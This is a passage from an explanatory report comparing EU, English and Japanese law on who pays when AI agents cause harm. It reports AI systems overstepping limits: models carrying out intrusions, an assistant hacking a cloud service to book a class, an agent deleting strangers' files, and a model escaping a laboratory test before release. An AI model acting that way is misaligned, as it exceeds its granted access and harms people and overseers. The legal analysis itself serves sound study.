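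Article 15 forbids contract terms and national laws, such as financial caps, that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. The provider in incident B therefore cannot rely on its terms of service, even if the consumer is one of its customers. But Article 15 protects only claims that the directive creates. Other rules, such as EU law on unfair terms in consumer contracts, govern a bank's contract term about lost money.

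Companies in the supply chain can still agree among themselves who will bear the cost. Article 12 expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small firm whose software it uses. Even then, the victim can claim the full amount from either company.

### The start date and national laws

The new rules cover only products that a business first supplies or uses in the EU after 8 December 2026. In the original text, they covered only products released after 9 December. The 1985 directive continues to apply only to products released before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap by changing the date in the new rules to 8 December.

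Agents placed on the market before the new directive applies stay under the old rules, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. Small updates do not move an agent to the new rules, but a substantial modification makes it a new product. Claimants may therefore argue that a major model upgrade in 2027 brought an older agent under the directive. It is also unclear when a provider places an online agent on the market, because EU product law usually considers each physical item separately, even if the same design has been on sale for years, and a cloud service has no separate items.

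A directive needs national legislation to take full effect. Germany's cabinet approved a bill on 17 December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, first debated it on 4 March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Germany*, 2026) and passed it in October. The act applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). It is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989.

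Most of the German bill follows from the directive. For example, Germany had to remove its liability ceiling, and BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) lists the removal among the bill's main features. The old act limited a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one product, or from several with the same defect, to 85 million euros. This limit could have mattered a great deal for widely used software, since a single defect may affect every customer at once.

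The rules on evidence met more resistance. In a submission published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German chambers of commerce warned that companies could lose trade secrets unless courts could examine them behind closed doors. They also feared that collective lawsuits with outside funding would put Germany at a disadvantage. The first concern is reasonable for a developer whose training methods are its main asset, but Article 9 already requires judges to have powers to protect trade secrets. How well those secrets are protected will depend on how German courts use these powers.

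Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky reports that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Because a person generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone, a victim in Austria must rely on the old act until the new law passes. Judges have to interpret the old act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. If a claim under the old act fails, the victim may be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

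### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives, one on product liability and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Both companies and individuals could have used the AI Liability Directive against deployers, but it would not have made anyone strictly liable.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed carelessness if they refused. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output if the claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the output and that the output had caused the damage. For AI systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption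 would have applied only where a court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute resumed in October 2026, after the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and called for the directive to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which she said nobody would excuse as innovative. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

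On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, similarly said at a summit in Dublin that the act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

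The AI Act, however, lets authorities demand information from companies and fine them, but the fines do not go to the victims. It can help a claimant indirectly, because a breach of a mandatory safety rule can raise a presumption of defect under the product liability directive or serve as evidence of negligence. A stronger argument for the withdrawal is that the proposal would have added EU presumptions to 27 different systems of fault law without removing the most important differences between them. The firm in incident B would still have had to prove that the deployer was careless, and national law would still have decided whether its 80,000 euro loss was recoverable.

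The gap Van Sparrentak identifies in testing is more definite. A company has a defence under the new directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If a model escapes from a laboratory test before release, its developer will probably have that defence. The most capable models may therefore fall outside strict liability when their developers know least about them. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, as Stanciuc notes.

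### What national fault law has to cover

Articles 2(4) and 6(3) of the directive leave other claims under national law intact. Victims will need to rely on national law for most losses to businesses, purely financial losses, damage from laboratory tests and claims against deployers. They must prove fault unless national law offers another basis for liability, and they cannot use the directive's presumptions.

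The result for the small firm in incident B may depend on the country. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects specific rights such as property, but not wealth in general. A court in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting data from a hard disk damaged the disk owner's property. But the firm's files were in cloud storage, on disks that belonged to someone else, so the firm would have to persuade a court to protect the data itself as a separate right, an idea German lawyers have debated for years.

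French law covers more types of loss. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, with no general exclusion for pure economic loss. The firm could claim its 80,000 euros in France if it proved the deployer was careless, for example by giving the agent access to folders it did not need. If the deployer had chosen a reputable agent, restricted its permissions and tested it first, the firm could easily fail to prove fault in either country.

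## England: the 2026 legal statement on AI harms

England has no statute on AI liability, and the EU's new directive does not apply there because of Brexit. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce argued in a legal statement of 7 July 2026 that judges can still deal with most claims by extending existing rules case by case. The 130-page statement covers the private law of England and Wales, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

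Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce. Six barristers drafted the statement in consultation with eight other experts, according to LawtechUK, the programme that publishes the Taskforce's work.

The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted earlier ones, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. In 2019, the Taskforce concluded that cryptoassets such as bitcoin can be property. A month later, the High Court accepted that reasoning in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019) and granted an injunction over bitcoin that an insurer had paid hackers as ransom. Judges will find it harder to adopt the AI statement in this way because the Taskforce often concludes that liability for AI will depend on the facts, whereas the question of whether bitcoin can be property has one answer.

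### Definition and scope

The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce traces most of the legal difficulty to three consequences of autonomy: the output does not follow predictably from the input, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result. The definition of AI matters much less in England than in California, where it determines whether section 1714.46 applies to a case. An English court would apply the same law of contract and negligence to a program that fell outside the Taskforce's definition.

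The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, a member of the expert group, lists the subjects the drafters left out, including data protection, intellectual property, the use of AI by public authorities and the formation of contracts by AI.

Because of that last exclusion, older cases apply to incident A. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per skin, as the parties had been negotiating, which made the goods about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer could not enforce the deal because it must have realised that the seller had made a mistake. In incident A, the retailer would have to prove that the seller must have realised the order was a mistake, which again raises the question of whose knowledge counts when a system accepts an order automatically.

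### Contracts along the supply chain

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. It saw "no special difficulty" in contracts about AI. The companies can agree on warranties, indemnities and caps on liability, as they would for any other software.

A&O Shearman describes a "squeezed middle" of companies that build applications on another firm's model. Such a company may be liable to its customers but unable to recover what it pays them from the model's developer. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly objected that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

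The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 already limits a business's freedom to exclude liability by contract. A business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, and many other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable. But a small deployer may have to sue a much larger supplier to find out whether a clause is reasonable.

Consumers have stronger rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If software they have bought damages their device or other digital content, the trader must repair the damage or pay for it if reasonable care would have prevented it. A customer whose own agent deleted the family photographs could rely on this rule, but the consumer in incident B could not because they had bought nothing from anyone involved.

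### Negligence and general-purpose models

Most victims without a contract will have to prove negligence. The Taskforce thought careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications were likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. In its main example, a radiologist who uses AI to review scans owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. The software's developer may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect.

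The Taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because these models have so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one. "Insufficiently tested" presumably refers to testing by the company that adapted the model, since otherwise a developer would benefit from its own failure to test.

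The Taskforce also compared these developers to knife manufacturers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes but are not generally liable for them. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), there are exceptions for AI that is obviously dangerous and lacks suitable safeguards, and for companies that could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a model could do far more widespread damage. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also refuse a request or close an account, whereas a knife manufacturer loses control of the knife once it sells it. The exception for preventable misuse could therefore apply to hosted models fairly often.

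A developer might also be liable for creating a source of danger that someone else then misuses. The Taskforce called this "not impossible" but expected such cases to be rare. The courts have let claims of this type proceed. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), a man fell to his death while dismantling an oil tanker in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal allowed his widow's claim to continue against a British company involved in selling the ship for scrap, because it was at least arguable that the company owed him a duty.

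A developer may be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously issued updates to address risks. This seems to punish responsible behaviour, but A&O Shearman argues that a company that does not fix a known fault is more likely to harm someone, and may be in breach for that reason if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

### Reasonable care in using an agent

The Taskforce was most specific about the care expected of professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and surveyors. A professional who fails to check that an AI system suits the task, or to oversee its output, is likely to be negligent. In some circumstances, a professional could also be negligent for not using AI, if a competent colleague would have used it. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects guidance from professional bodies to influence the courts, and notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors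 has already issued some.

The advice on oversight is hard to apply to software agents, because people use them mainly to avoid approving each step. A court could instead accept review of only the riskier steps, such as deletions and large payments. In *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), Clyde & Co expects judges to ask about testing, safeguards and monitoring in negligence claims generally. The deployer in incident B would struggle to answer those questions if it had let the agent permanently delete files without a trial run.

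### When the agent acts on its own

An agent's decision resembles an independent human decision that can break the chain of causation, but the victim cannot sue the agent. The Taskforce therefore thought it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. California reached a similar position through legislation.

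The outcome depends largely on how broadly a court defines the kind of act. Deleting the wrong files is an obvious risk of giving an agent permission to delete, so the defendants in incident B would probably lose on this point. The case of Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud service to book her an exercise class, is harder to decide.

In Pinsent Masons' summary, the Taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. But according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also acknowledged that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Both can be true because greater autonomy leaves the deployer with less control, which makes the developer a more natural defendant, but also increases the range of things an agent might do that nobody foresaw.

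### Proving the cause

A claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the agent would have done with better instructions or narrower permissions. The parties can use expert evidence and simulations to compare what happened with what might have happened. A court may also view the claimant's evidence more favourably if the defendant failed to keep records that would have helped. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a ferry company had never measured the noise that a sailor said had damaged his hearing. A court could treat a deployer that keeps no logs in a similar way.

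The final statement also discusses material contribution, which the January draft did not. Suppose three faults led to the deletion in incident B: the model confused similar folder names, the provider's default permissions were too broad, and the deployer's instructions were vague. If any two would have been enough, each company could truthfully argue that the files would have been deleted even without its mistake. Under the material contribution principle, the victims may need to show only that each company's breach of duty contributed materially to the damage. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Supreme Court recently endorsed the principle in general terms, and that the Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" not to apply it to AI.

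*Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) created a more radical exception. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and medical science could not establish whose fibres had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce mentioned this as a possible approach where proof is systematically impossible. But English courts have not applied it outside personal injury, so it is unlikely to help people who have lost files.

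Claimants can also lose part of their compensation through their own carelessness. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

### Employers, hospitals and duties they cannot delegate

Because software is not a legal person, the Taskforce limited vicarious liability to wrongs by people who use AI. Some organisations also owe non-delegable duties, meaning that they remain responsible even if someone else does the work. If a faulty diagnostic tool harms a patient, the NHS trust that runs the hospital cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, the trust would probably seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

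The trust can be liable even if it took every reasonable step itself. It is less clear whether it is liable if the developer was careful too. In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a school was responsible for the carelessness of swimming instructors it did not employ. On that reasoning, a patient might still need to prove that somebody was careless. The duty also depends on an existing relationship, such as that between school and pupil. The victims in incident B have no such relationship with the deployer.

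### False statements by chatbots

For negligent misstatement, the Taskforce considered whether a person or company had made the chatbot's statement its own. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority will probably be responsible for the chatbot's answers, so an English court would likely reach the same result as the Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statement.

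A clear warning that the text is AI-generated and unreviewed may protect the provider. The Munich court, in its ruling on Google's search summaries, was less willing to accept that users should check the answers themselves, but the claimants in that case were the subjects of the false statements. A warning helps a defendant show that a reader should not have relied on an answer, but it is a much weaker defence against a claim by a company whose reputation the answer has damaged.

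Defamation law covers those victims. Under the final statement, a company counts as a publisher if it participated in or authorised the publication. This is more likely if it reviewed the text by hand or deliberately used AI to publish to the public as part of its business. A company might therefore reduce its risk by not reading what its AI writes, but Whittaker adds that several common defences are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed.

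Deceit is harder to prove. The developer or user must have intended the AI to produce a false statement, or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

### Software and the Consumer Protection Act

Strict liability in Great Britain comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective "goods". The Taskforce thought that software on its own was unlikely to qualify, although AI built into a robot or a car could. Judges have made the same distinction in sales law. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a council lost money because faulty software had overstated the number of local taxpayers. One of the appeal judges commented that a disk containing a program counts as goods but that the program itself does not. On that view, most software agents would probably not count as goods, because customers rarely receive them on disks.

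The consumer in incident B would therefore have no claim under the act, although the new EU directive would probably cover the same 3,000-euro loss. The result may differ within the United Kingdom because Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, may close this gap. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), it called the 1987 act "no longer fit for purpose". On 8 October 2026 it opened a consultation, described on its *Product liability* page, that runs until 14 January 2027. Its provisional proposals resemble the EU directive in many respects:

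- Software and AI systems would count as products, including when a supplier delivers them by download.
- Victims could claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and for damage to property they use for both private and professional purposes.
- Courts could presume a defect, subject to rebuttal, and share the risk between the parties in cases with exceptional problems of evidence.
- Online marketplaces and fulfilment service providers could be liable.

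The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, after which Parliament would still have to legislate. The government plans a separate consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology, according to Martin's report on the October budget (*UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, 2026).

### Is existing law enough?

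The Taskforce's central claim is that AI creates no greater difficulties than earlier technologies did, and that a flexible common law system can handle them. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) describes the related theme that the lack of AI legislation does not leave victims without remedies.

The claim that judges will always have a rule to apply is easier to defend than the claim that victims will have a remedy. The Taskforce accepted that where nobody was at fault and strict liability does not apply, the loss "lies where it falls", which means the victim gets no compensation even though the law is clear.

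Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts, so the Taskforce's conclusions are mostly predictions. Mishcon de Reya wrote of the January draft that significant questions would remain until judges had decided actual cases. The Law Gazette reported a warning that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

The cost of proof may prevent many of those cases from reaching a judge. The consumer's claim in incident B would go through the small claims procedure, which covers most disputes worth up to £10,000. The winner usually recovers no lawyers' fees and at most £750 for an expert, which would not pay for much investigation of an AI agent. The firm could recover more of its costs if it won, but if it lost it would normally have to pay some of the deployer's. *Empowering people to hold tech accountable*, a paper from the British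 think tank IPPR, argues that civil procedure thwarts attempts to hold technology companies to account. Claimants can share the expense by bringing a group claim, but in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because it included no proof of damage to each of them.

Pure economic loss is the largest gap in protection for people harmed by software agents. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), a contractor carelessly cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, because both losses followed from damage to its property. It did not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from further production while the power was off.

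As in the United States, the victims in incident B would need a court to treat deleted files as damaged property. The English precedents are discouraging. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that nobody can possess an electronic database as they can a physical object. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal court accepted that a hacker had damaged computer disks by altering the data on them, but the disks in incident B belong to the cloud company, not the victims.

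According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the draft statement dealt with economic harm under professional negligence, negligent misstatement and defamation. None of these covers the deletion of a stranger's files, because the deployer neither advised the victims nor published anything about them. The consumer might have a claim under data protection law if the files contained personal data, but the firm might not recover its 80,000 euros even if it proved the deployer was careless.

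### The exception for self-driving vehicles

For self-driving vehicles, Parliament has supplemented the common law with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which applies across Great Britain. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so any dispute over the software is between companies.

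The act covers death, injury and most property damage, but not damage to the vehicle itself. Compensation can be lower if the victim was partly to blame. An insurer can exclude or limit its liability to a policyholder who made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

If a self-driving van crashed into the small firm's office and destroyed its server, the van's insurer would have to pay for the damage. But if a software agent erased the same files from cloud storage, the firm would have to identify a defendant, prove carelessness and overcome the rule on economic loss.

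The scheme would be difficult to extend to all software agents. Parliament built it on motor insurance, which drivers already had to buy, and on a register that links each vehicle to a keeper. Deployers of software agents do not have to register or insure them. Insurers would also find the risk harder to price, because a faulty update could make thousands of agents delete files on the same afternoon, while a vehicle can hit only what is in its path.

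## Japan: the 2026 guidance on civil liability

Japan, like England, has no general statute on who pays when AI causes harm. The main official text is the *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published on 9 April 2026. Under it, a deployer's duty of care depends on the role people keep in the decision. If a business uses AI only to help its staff decide, the staff must take the usual care over each decision. If the business can justify letting the AI decide, it must build and run the whole process well, but it does not have to catch every mistake. Japan's strict product liability does not cover software on its own, so a victim can go uncompensated when a well-run agent makes an error.

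### Status and scope

A study group of legal and technical experts, chaired by Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University, prepared the guidance. The group held its first four meetings between August 2025 and January 2026, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments March 2026* (2026). In its press release, METI said that businesses hesitated to develop or adopt AI partly because few court decisions dealt with liability for it.

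The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new rules. METI warns that judges might not adopt its views and that changes in technology might make those views outdated. The ministry also wants to promote the use of AI, so a claimant's lawyer could argue that its views should be treated with some caution.

The study group concentrated on harm to third parties under tort law and kept its hypothetical cases simple. It did not examine open-source AI, or cases like the PocketOS deletion, in which the developer, the provider and the deployer are all separate companies.

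Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, the claimant must prove negligence, the infringement of a right or legally protected interest, damage and causation. Negligence means failing to avoid harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Article 715 makes employers liable for torts their employees commit at work, and under Article 719 people who jointly cause damage are each liable for all of it.

Article 709 can cover a purely financial loss because, unlike section 823(1) of the German code, it is not confined to a list of rights. But the victims in incident B could still have trouble proving that anyone owed them a duty. In 2009, the Tokyo District Court rejected a claim by people whose data vanished when a hosting company's server failed. The court found that the company, which had no contract with them, had no duty to them to prevent the loss, partly because they could easily have made copies.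 The deployer in incident B is in a weaker position than the hosting company because its own agent deleted the files, but it would no doubt still argue that the victims should have kept a backup.

### Two categories of AI

METI calls the first category "assistive/supportive" AI, which helps people decide but leaves the final judgment or action to a person. METI puts most current AI in this category. The deployer's liability depends on whether that person took reasonable care, and following the AI neither raises nor lowers that standard.

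In one of METI's cases, a lawyer asks an AI service to analyse a dispute. The service cites several precedents that do not exist, the lawyer does not check them, and the client loses in court. The lawyer would probably be liable, because any competent lawyer would have checked whether the precedents existed. The companies that supplied the AI would probably not be liable, provided they had clearly explained its limits.

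Some AI has to stay in this category because it cannot replace human judgment in a particular setting or because the law requires a human decision. An image generator, for example, stays in it because its pictures might infringe someone's rights, so a person should review them before a business publishes them.

"Dependable/substitutive" AI, the second category, replaces all or part of a person's judgment, and its users rely on what it produces. It has to pass two tests:

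- **Necessity.** The AI must bring benefits that would be hard to achieve if a person made the final decision. It might handle more work than people can, for example, or work at times when staff are hard to find.
- **Accuracy and safety.** The AI must do the work at least as well as a reasonable person in the same job, or control the risk of harm adequately by comparison with one.

An AI that falls short in part of the job can still qualify if the business process as a whole reaches the human standard, for example because staff check the difficult cases. Meeting an industry safety standard also counts in the AI's favour. If an AI is difficult to compare with a person, a court could also weigh its benefits against its risks, unless it might seriously harm someone's life or health. METI expects the standard to rise as reliable automated systems become common, since courts could then compare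 an AI with those systems instead of with a person.

In a case that shows how the tests work, an inspection company uses X-rays and AI to look for metal fragments in a manufacturer's bags. Under specified conditions, the AI finds about 98% of foreign objects a millimetre or larger, and it passes uncertain images to human inspectors. The combined process is more accurate than inspection by people alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious mistake, the AI misses a two-centimetre box cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

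METI thinks this AI very likely belongs in the second category. The inspection company would therefore not be negligent merely because nobody had checked the image that the AI got wrong. A court would examine how the company built the process, including which images it sent to people and how experienced those people were. It would also examine how the company ran it, including whether the company checked the AI for deterioration and used past errors to improve it.

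The developer has more to do when nobody will review the AI's output. It must make the AI as accurate as is reasonably feasible, consider safeguards for the errors that remain, and tell the deployer where people should stay involved. For assistive AI, a clear explanation of limits and risks is usually enough, because the developer can expect the deployer to correct bad output.

### From car navigation to cash machines

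METI's two categories have precedents in court decisions about older machines. A 2018 judgment of the Fukushima District Court illustrates the first. A driver followed a car navigation system onto a narrow road with trees growing into it, scratched the car and sued the system's manufacturers. The court rejected the claim. It reasoned that no such system could have up-to-date information on every road, that the driver was best placed to see the danger, and that drivers were instructed, both on the screen and in the manual, to go by actual conditions. The driver should have relied on their own judgment, so the court found no causal link between the directions and the scratches.

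In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the lawyers Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026) also discuss a 2004 judgment about an aircraft crash. The claimants argued that the autopilot's design let it work against the pilots' manual controls, but the court blamed the pilots, who had not properly understood the system. Yamada and colleagues infer that courts used to put great weight on the user's judgment. They doubt that this will last, because AI has improved and people rely on it far more.

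For the second category, METI drew on the Supreme Court's decisions on cash machines. Article 478 of the Civil Code protects a person who pays the wrong recipient in good faith and without negligence. No bank employee is involved when a machine pays out, so the court had to look beyond employees' conduct to decide whether the bank was negligent.

In the 1993 case, someone had withdrawn money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. The court held that the bank could rely on a disclaimer in its terms unless there were exceptional circumstances, such as poor management of PINs. The card's magnetic stripe contained the PIN, and a commercially available reader could decode it. But decoding it took some knowledge of computers, and the court did not consider the system insecure enough to invalidate the disclaimer.

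The depositor won the 2003 case. A thief had stolen the depositor's car with the passbook inside, and the PIN matched the licence plate number. The bank had never told its customers that its machines would pay out on a passbook. The Supreme Court held that a bank is free of negligence only if it has taken care to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible in installing and managing the system as a whole.

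METI applies the same reasoning to AI that works without human review. This is a sensible way to find negligence when nobody made the harmful decision, but the analogy has two weaknesses. The bank's customers had agreed to its terms and could look after their cards and PINs, whereas the strangers in incident B had agreed to nothing and may not have known that the agent existed. A cash machine also applies a fixed rule, so a bank can test it far more thoroughly than a deployer can test an agent that chooses its own steps.

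Japan's parliament also found this negligence test inadequate for bank customers. In 2005 it passed a statute that made banks cover most losses that individual customers suffer when criminals use forged or stolen cards at cash machines. The test that METI borrowed therefore no longer decides most disputes of the kind it came from.

### The customer-support agent

Hypothetical case 7 is METI's only case about a software agent, and METI presents it as a supplementary discussion. A business that sells online courses uses an agent to answer most customer enquiries. The agent can search the seller's manuals and product information as well as the internet. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy. The seller's records list the course as ineligible, but the agent finds web pages suggesting that the subsidy is widely available. It tells the customer that the course qualifies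 and recommends considering it. The customer enrols and later learns that there is no subsidy for the course.

A false description of a product can be a tort under Article 709, because a seller has a duty to explain what it is selling. METI expects courts to demand a high level of care here, since the subsidy was an important reason to buy and the customer was a consumer.

The agent could fall into either category. It passes the necessity test fairly easily, because customers wait much less and can get specific answers at night and on holidays. If shorter queues are enough, few businesses will fail this test. Accuracy is harder to establish, because the seller would have to show that the agent, together with any staff who handle difficult questions, answers at least as well as a reasonable person doing the job. The table shows what a court might then expect of each company.

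| Party | If the agent is dependable/substitutive | If the agent is assistive/supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the course seller) | Choose an accurate enough agent, pass risky questions to staff where necessary, learn from wrong answers, and warn customers that AI is answering and may be wrong | Have staff check answers that matter to a purchase, and employ enough of them to do so |
| Developer | Design the agent to handle outside information and tools properly, and explain where people should stay involved | Explain the agent's functions, limits and main risks, and add safeguards against unexpected behaviour that the deployer cannot easily manage |

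METI does not decide who would win. If the agent is assistive, the seller is in a weak position, because it let an unchecked answer on an important point reach a customer. If the agent is dependable, the seller has a defence, but not an obviously good one. The seller already had the right answer in its records, and instructing the agent to prefer those records to the open internet would presumably have been easy. A court would want to know why the agent had no such instruction, or what unusual chain of events made the agent ignore it.

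The tribunal in the Air Canada case took a simpler approach and treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own. METI's approach gives a careful business a better chance to defend itself, but a customer with a small claim must argue about how the company designed its enquiry system. In METI's view, a clear warning that an AI is answering and may be wrong could also be important evidence of reasonable care.

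The customer may have an easier claim outside tort law. Japan's Consumer Contract Act lets consumers cancel a contract if a business misled them with a false statement about an important matter, even if the business was not careless. The customer would still have to persuade a court that the agent's answer counts as the seller's statement.

### The weight of official AI guidelines

METI often refers businesses to the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which it issues jointly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The guidelines recommend that companies analyse the risks of their AI, design a management system to control those risks and revise it as problems appear.

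Neither following nor ignoring the guidelines automatically decides whether a company was negligent, but compliance can help a defendant on both parts of the negligence test. If a company analysed its risks properly and an unusual risk still emerged, its efforts are evidence that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it foresaw the risk and took proportionate measures, those measures are evidence that it did enough to avoid the harm. A deployer can also point out that it checked whether its supplier held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and whether the product suited its own needs.

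For software agents, this help is so far limited. When METI wrote the guidance, officials were still working out which measures to recommend for agents, so the discussion of case 7 repeatedly defers to future editions. The next is due in March 2027. It would set out separate measures for developers, providers and users, such as minimal permissions and ways to stop a malfunctioning agent, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). A recommendation on minimal permissions would help the victims in incident B prove negligence.

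Japan may also add some binding duties. On 18 November, a Cabinet Office working group presented an outline for revising the country's 2025 AI Act, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Companies, including foreign ones, that provide powerful AI that criminals could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism would have to take safety measures and report to the government. They would face penalties only if they disobeyed an order or a demand for a report. As with the EU's AI Act, a breach of these duties could help victims only indirectly, as evidence of negligence.

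### Software and the Product Liability Act

Japan's Product Liability Act, in force since 1995, makes manufacturers strictly liable if a defect in their product injures someone or damages property. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), importers and companies that put their own name on a product as its manufacturer are also liable, but mere retailers are not. The Act defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable thing. METI confirms that this definition excludes AI and other software, so the provider of the cloud agent in incident B would not be strictly liable.

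The Product Liability Act may apply if the software is part of a machine. In another of METI's cases, a warehouse robot's diagnostic AI tells a worker to switch off a battery safeguard. The battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to stored goods. METI thinks the act could apply even if the AI runs on a remote server, because the manufacturer supplies it as part of the robot and the robot's screen displays its advice. A company that sells similar advice without a robot would face only a negligence claim.

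Where the act applies, it covers more victims than the EU's directive because businesses can claim for damage to their property, as Japan's Consumer Commission notes in a comparison of the two systems, 消費者委員会 (2025). If Japan simply added software to its definition of a product, the small firm in incident B might have a strict liability claim that it lacks in Europe, though it would still have to persuade a court that its files were property.

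Updates cause a further difficulty, because courts judge whether a product was defective as of the time the manufacturer delivered it. Suppose a robot works properly when delivered, but a later update makes it underestimate its stopping distance and it hits a worker. Some members of METI's study group thought the act applies only if the robot already had a fault at delivery that made an update necessary. Others thought courts should take account of everything up to the last update if the parties expected updates from the start. The second view fits how companies sell software today, but it requires reading "delivery" more broadly than usual.

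According to Yamada and colleagues, a manufacturer that fails to issue a necessary update is not liable under the act, though it may be liable in negligence. They mention a series of deaths from gas water heaters that other people had modified after delivery. The manufacturer knew of the danger but did not recall the heaters, and a court held it liable in tort.

Apart from its limitation periods, the act has hardly changed in 30 years. The Consumer Affairs Agency has been studying the new EU directive, but Yamada and colleagues see no clear sign yet that Japan will extend the act to software. The Consumer Commission heard evidence about the act from a consultancy and a lawyer in June, according to its agenda (消費者委員会, 2026).

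### Getting hold of the evidence

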